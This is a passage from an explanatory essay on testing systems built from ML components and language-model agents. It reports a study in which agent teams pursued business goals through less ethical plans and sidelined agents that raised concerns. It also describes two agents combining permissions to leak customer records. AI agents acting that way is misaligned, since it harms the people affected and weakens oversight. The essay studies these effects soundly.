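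However, their method favours the ranker. It is the last component, so when workers chose its output they were choosing the final caption, which workers then rated. The experiment also simulated nearly perfect components, whereas engineers usually make partial improvements, like the one that backfired in the car detector.

### Defined by examples

The deeper cause of these problems is that engineers define a learned component by giving it examples and a loss function, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The captioner's builders did this because they couldn't write down what makes a caption correct. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) makes the same point about machine learning in general.

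If every component of the tax program is correct, so is the program, but a system's accuracy can't be calculated from the accuracy of its components alone. Suppose two components are each right 95% of the time and the system needs both to be right. It will succeed 95% of the time if they fail on the same inputs and 90% if they never fail on the same input. With 20 such components, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. The result depends on which inputs each component gets wrong, and the separate scores don't show that.

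A downstream model can also learn to rely on the mistakes it receives. Sculley and colleagues summarise the general problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a model's input signal is miscalibrated, perhaps with values that are consistently too high, and the model learns to compensate during training. If another team then corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model's adjustment becomes a source of error. Engineers sometimes deliberately train a second model to correct the first one's outputs for a slightly different problem, then a third to correct the second's. This can lead to what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, where making any one model more accurate makes the system worse.

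That slogan is an exaggeration, since the captioner's gains were nearly additive. Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem, as with call forwarding and call waiting. Kästner and colleagues also describe two blog plugins, one that replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiling face. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather tag by replacing its final ":]". Neither plugin's author could have prevented this without considering the other plugin, and there are far too many plugins for an author to consider them all.

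Kästner and colleagues conclude that people should still decompose systems, because they can't understand large ones any other way, but should expect the parts to interact. One approach is to decide in advance how to settle conflicts. If several components of a self-driving car suggest different speeds, for example, the car can take the lowest. This rule works without a full specification of any component, but it depends on knowing that slower is usually safer. For most outputs of a general AI system, there is no similar direction that is usually safer.

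### Swapping a language model

When the component is a language model, its specification is often a written prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied whether models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, for three tasks, and wrote prompts that each included half of the requirements for a task. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

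That behaviour was fragile. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model with a newer version from the same family, performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce easily skimmed text. A developer who had not written this requirement down would probably not have tested for it.

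The models followed each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grew, so stating every requirement wasn't a solution. Newer models probably handle long prompts better, but a developer still has to think of a requirement before stating it.

A new model can also change how much the other parts help. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model reviews its own work. On questions that require several facts, adding reflection to tools lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.28 to 0.21 but raised that of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.37 to 0.44. The 70-billion-parameter result comes from one run on 100 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

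The smaller model scored 0.23 with tools alone and 0.18 with all five additions, averaged over ten runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, the number of additions made almost no difference. Harmful interference between components may therefore matter less as models improve.

Liu's results also give some support to testing components separately. For the smaller model, a formula that gave each addition a fixed value, whatever else was present, accounted for 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations. It also predicted held-out combinations better than a formula with a term for every pair. Much of this success probably reflects the large effect of tools, since combinations with tools averaged 0.20 and those without averaged 0.04. Knowing that tools help a lot is useful, but it isn't enough to decide whether to add reflection.

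*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) found similar regularity in agents' behaviour, rather than their scores. The researchers measured how each component shifted an agent's behaviour, then added the shifts to predict the effect of two components together. The predicted and actual shifts pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). The median fell to 0.63 in ALFWorld, one of the other environments they tried.

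### Predicting a team from its members

Engineers also build systems from several language-model agents that divide a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models working alone and in four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, single agents averaged 35% and teams with a coordinator averaged 63%. On a planning task based on Minecraft, single agents averaged 57%, teams with a coordinator 28%, and teams whose members worked independently 17%.

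The financial work divides into parts, such as reading news and searching company filings. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before, so the teams used up their budgets on messages about steps that a single agent would simply have taken. The models were the same in both cases, so their individual scores couldn't have shown whether a team would help.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict the score of each combination of model, team and task from the model's general capability, the single agent's score, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. On combinations left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 37% of the variation, or 41% with a measure of capability based on the tasks themselves. A simpler formula with only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 36%. The coordination measures added little, although the researchers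 had to run the teams to get them.

The full formula was better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations left out, compared with 54% for a formula based on capability alone. But those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the formula would work on a new kind of task.

Better members still tend to make better teams. In Kim and colleagues' data, more capable models did better under every kind of organisation. *IF-MAP* (2026) reports experiments in which one agent in a team was given a stronger model and the others were left unchanged. Averaged over the choice of agent, the upgrade raised scores in all six test settings, by about 6.6 points overall. Upgrading a particular agent can still do nothing or make the team worse even if the average rises, so the researchers developed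 a method for choosing which agent to upgrade.

Adding a component is riskier than upgrading one. *The Future is Agentic*, a 2025 study of recommender systems, added an agent to evaluate another agent's recommendations. For typical users, ranking quality was 3.8% lower than with a single call to the model, and the cost was about four times as high. The single call already produced good rankings, so the evaluator had few mistakes to correct and could easily introduce new ones.

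### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Developers mostly test language models for harmful behaviour one at a time. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results carry over to teams. They created two software projects and ten consulting assignments, such as raising a bank's profits. They based the consulting assignments on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. Either a single agent or a team of agents running the same model did the work.

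Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents produced work that served the business goals better than single agents' work but was less ethical by the standards Anthropic had trained the model to follow. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents. Single agents refused more assignments, but about 78% of the gap in the automated ethics scores remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

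The transcripts suggest two reasons. A manager agent divided the assignment into narrow jobs, and agents working on a financial projection or a web search rarely considered whether the overall plan was harmful. When other agents did raise ethical concerns, the rest sometimes ignored them and stopped messaging them. Information hiding is useful to programmers, but here it can keep an agent from noticing the purpose of its work.

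A better model narrowed the gap between single agents and teams on some tasks but not on others. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting assignments. On a project to recommend news articles, both single agents and teams behaved better, but the gap stayed at 0.14. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. Teams are therefore not always less safe than their members, but a good result for a single agent doesn't guarantee a good result for a team.

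Groups can also develop biases that their members lack. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that language models trying to agree on a choice can amplify individual biases, overturn them or create new ones. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes similar shifts when three agents discuss moral dilemmas.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) argues mathematically that checking components separately can't guarantee a safe system, even if no agent behaves badly, and that better component design can't fix this. For example, suppose one agent can read customers' records but can't send messages outside the company, and another can send such messages but can't read the records. The two together can leak the records, though neither can alone.

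The conclusion is right for rules that forbid a combination of abilities, but not for every safety property. If no agent can send messages outside the company, and working together doesn't give them a new way to do so, the group can't either. Formal contracts between modules can also guarantee some safety properties of the whole system. An engineer has to work out which properties carry over and test the system directly for the rest.

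### What to test and when

Components are more likely to behave as expected if engineers test them on inputs that the real system produces. A Point-RCNN pedestrian detector scores 55 with true disparities but only 34 with estimated ones, so a test on clean data would greatly overstate its performance. Tests on realistic inputs show how well a component handles errors from the components that feed it, especially if engineers separate the results by conditions such as distance. But these tests can't show whether the component's output suits the models that use it. If that output also affects the components that supply its inputs, recorded inputs go out of date when the component changes.

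Engineers therefore need to rerun tests of the whole system after every change, including an update to a language model that someone else maintains. Rerunning these tests is the most direct way to catch a self-defeating improvement, but it is a poor way to find causes. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a chain of eight agents in which no result that users see can be traced to a particular agent, and the system's logs provided separate evidence about only three of the agents.

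Whole-system tests also miss small or rare failures. If a system succeeds at half its tasks and engineers draw a new sample for each version, they need about 20,000 tasks per version for a one-point drop to equal two standard errors. With 20 tasks, the number Kim and colleagues used for two of their benchmarks because of the cost, the standard error of the difference is 16 points. Reusing the same tasks for both versions usually reduces the uncertainty and lets engineers look for individual cases that used to succeed and now fail, which a rising average can hide. Kästner and colleagues suggest adding tests for behaviour that no change elsewhere should break, such as detecting an obvious traffic light.

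A written record of each part's assumptions helps engineers decide which tests to rerun. For the disparity model, the record might list every model that uses its output and the distances at which each one needs accuracy. With that record, the team would have known that an improvement at short range could harm the car detectors. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output so that nobody can use it without the owner's knowledge. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of a signal until engineers have checked its replacement, though the copy becomes outdated and costs money to maintain.

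Even a guarantee can depend on an assumption that stops being true. *MonoScale* (2026) proves that adding agents to a team with its method never lowers performance, as long as plans that don't use a new agent work as well as before. Engineers can monitor a stated assumption like this one, but not one that nobody knows about, such as a detector's reliance on a flaw in its training data.

Finally, engineers can replace stubs one at a time, as in Yamakawa's stub-driven development. This shows which replacement triggered a problem, though the fault may lie in a neighbouring component that depended on the stub. Engineers may also reject a good component because its neighbours can't yet make use of it. Correcting the captioner's activities didn't help by itself, but Nushi and colleagues expected improvements to the detector to help more with a language model that had better common sense. Some replacements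 are therefore worth testing in pairs. Ten components form only 45 pairs, so this takes far fewer runs than testing every combination of old and new versions.
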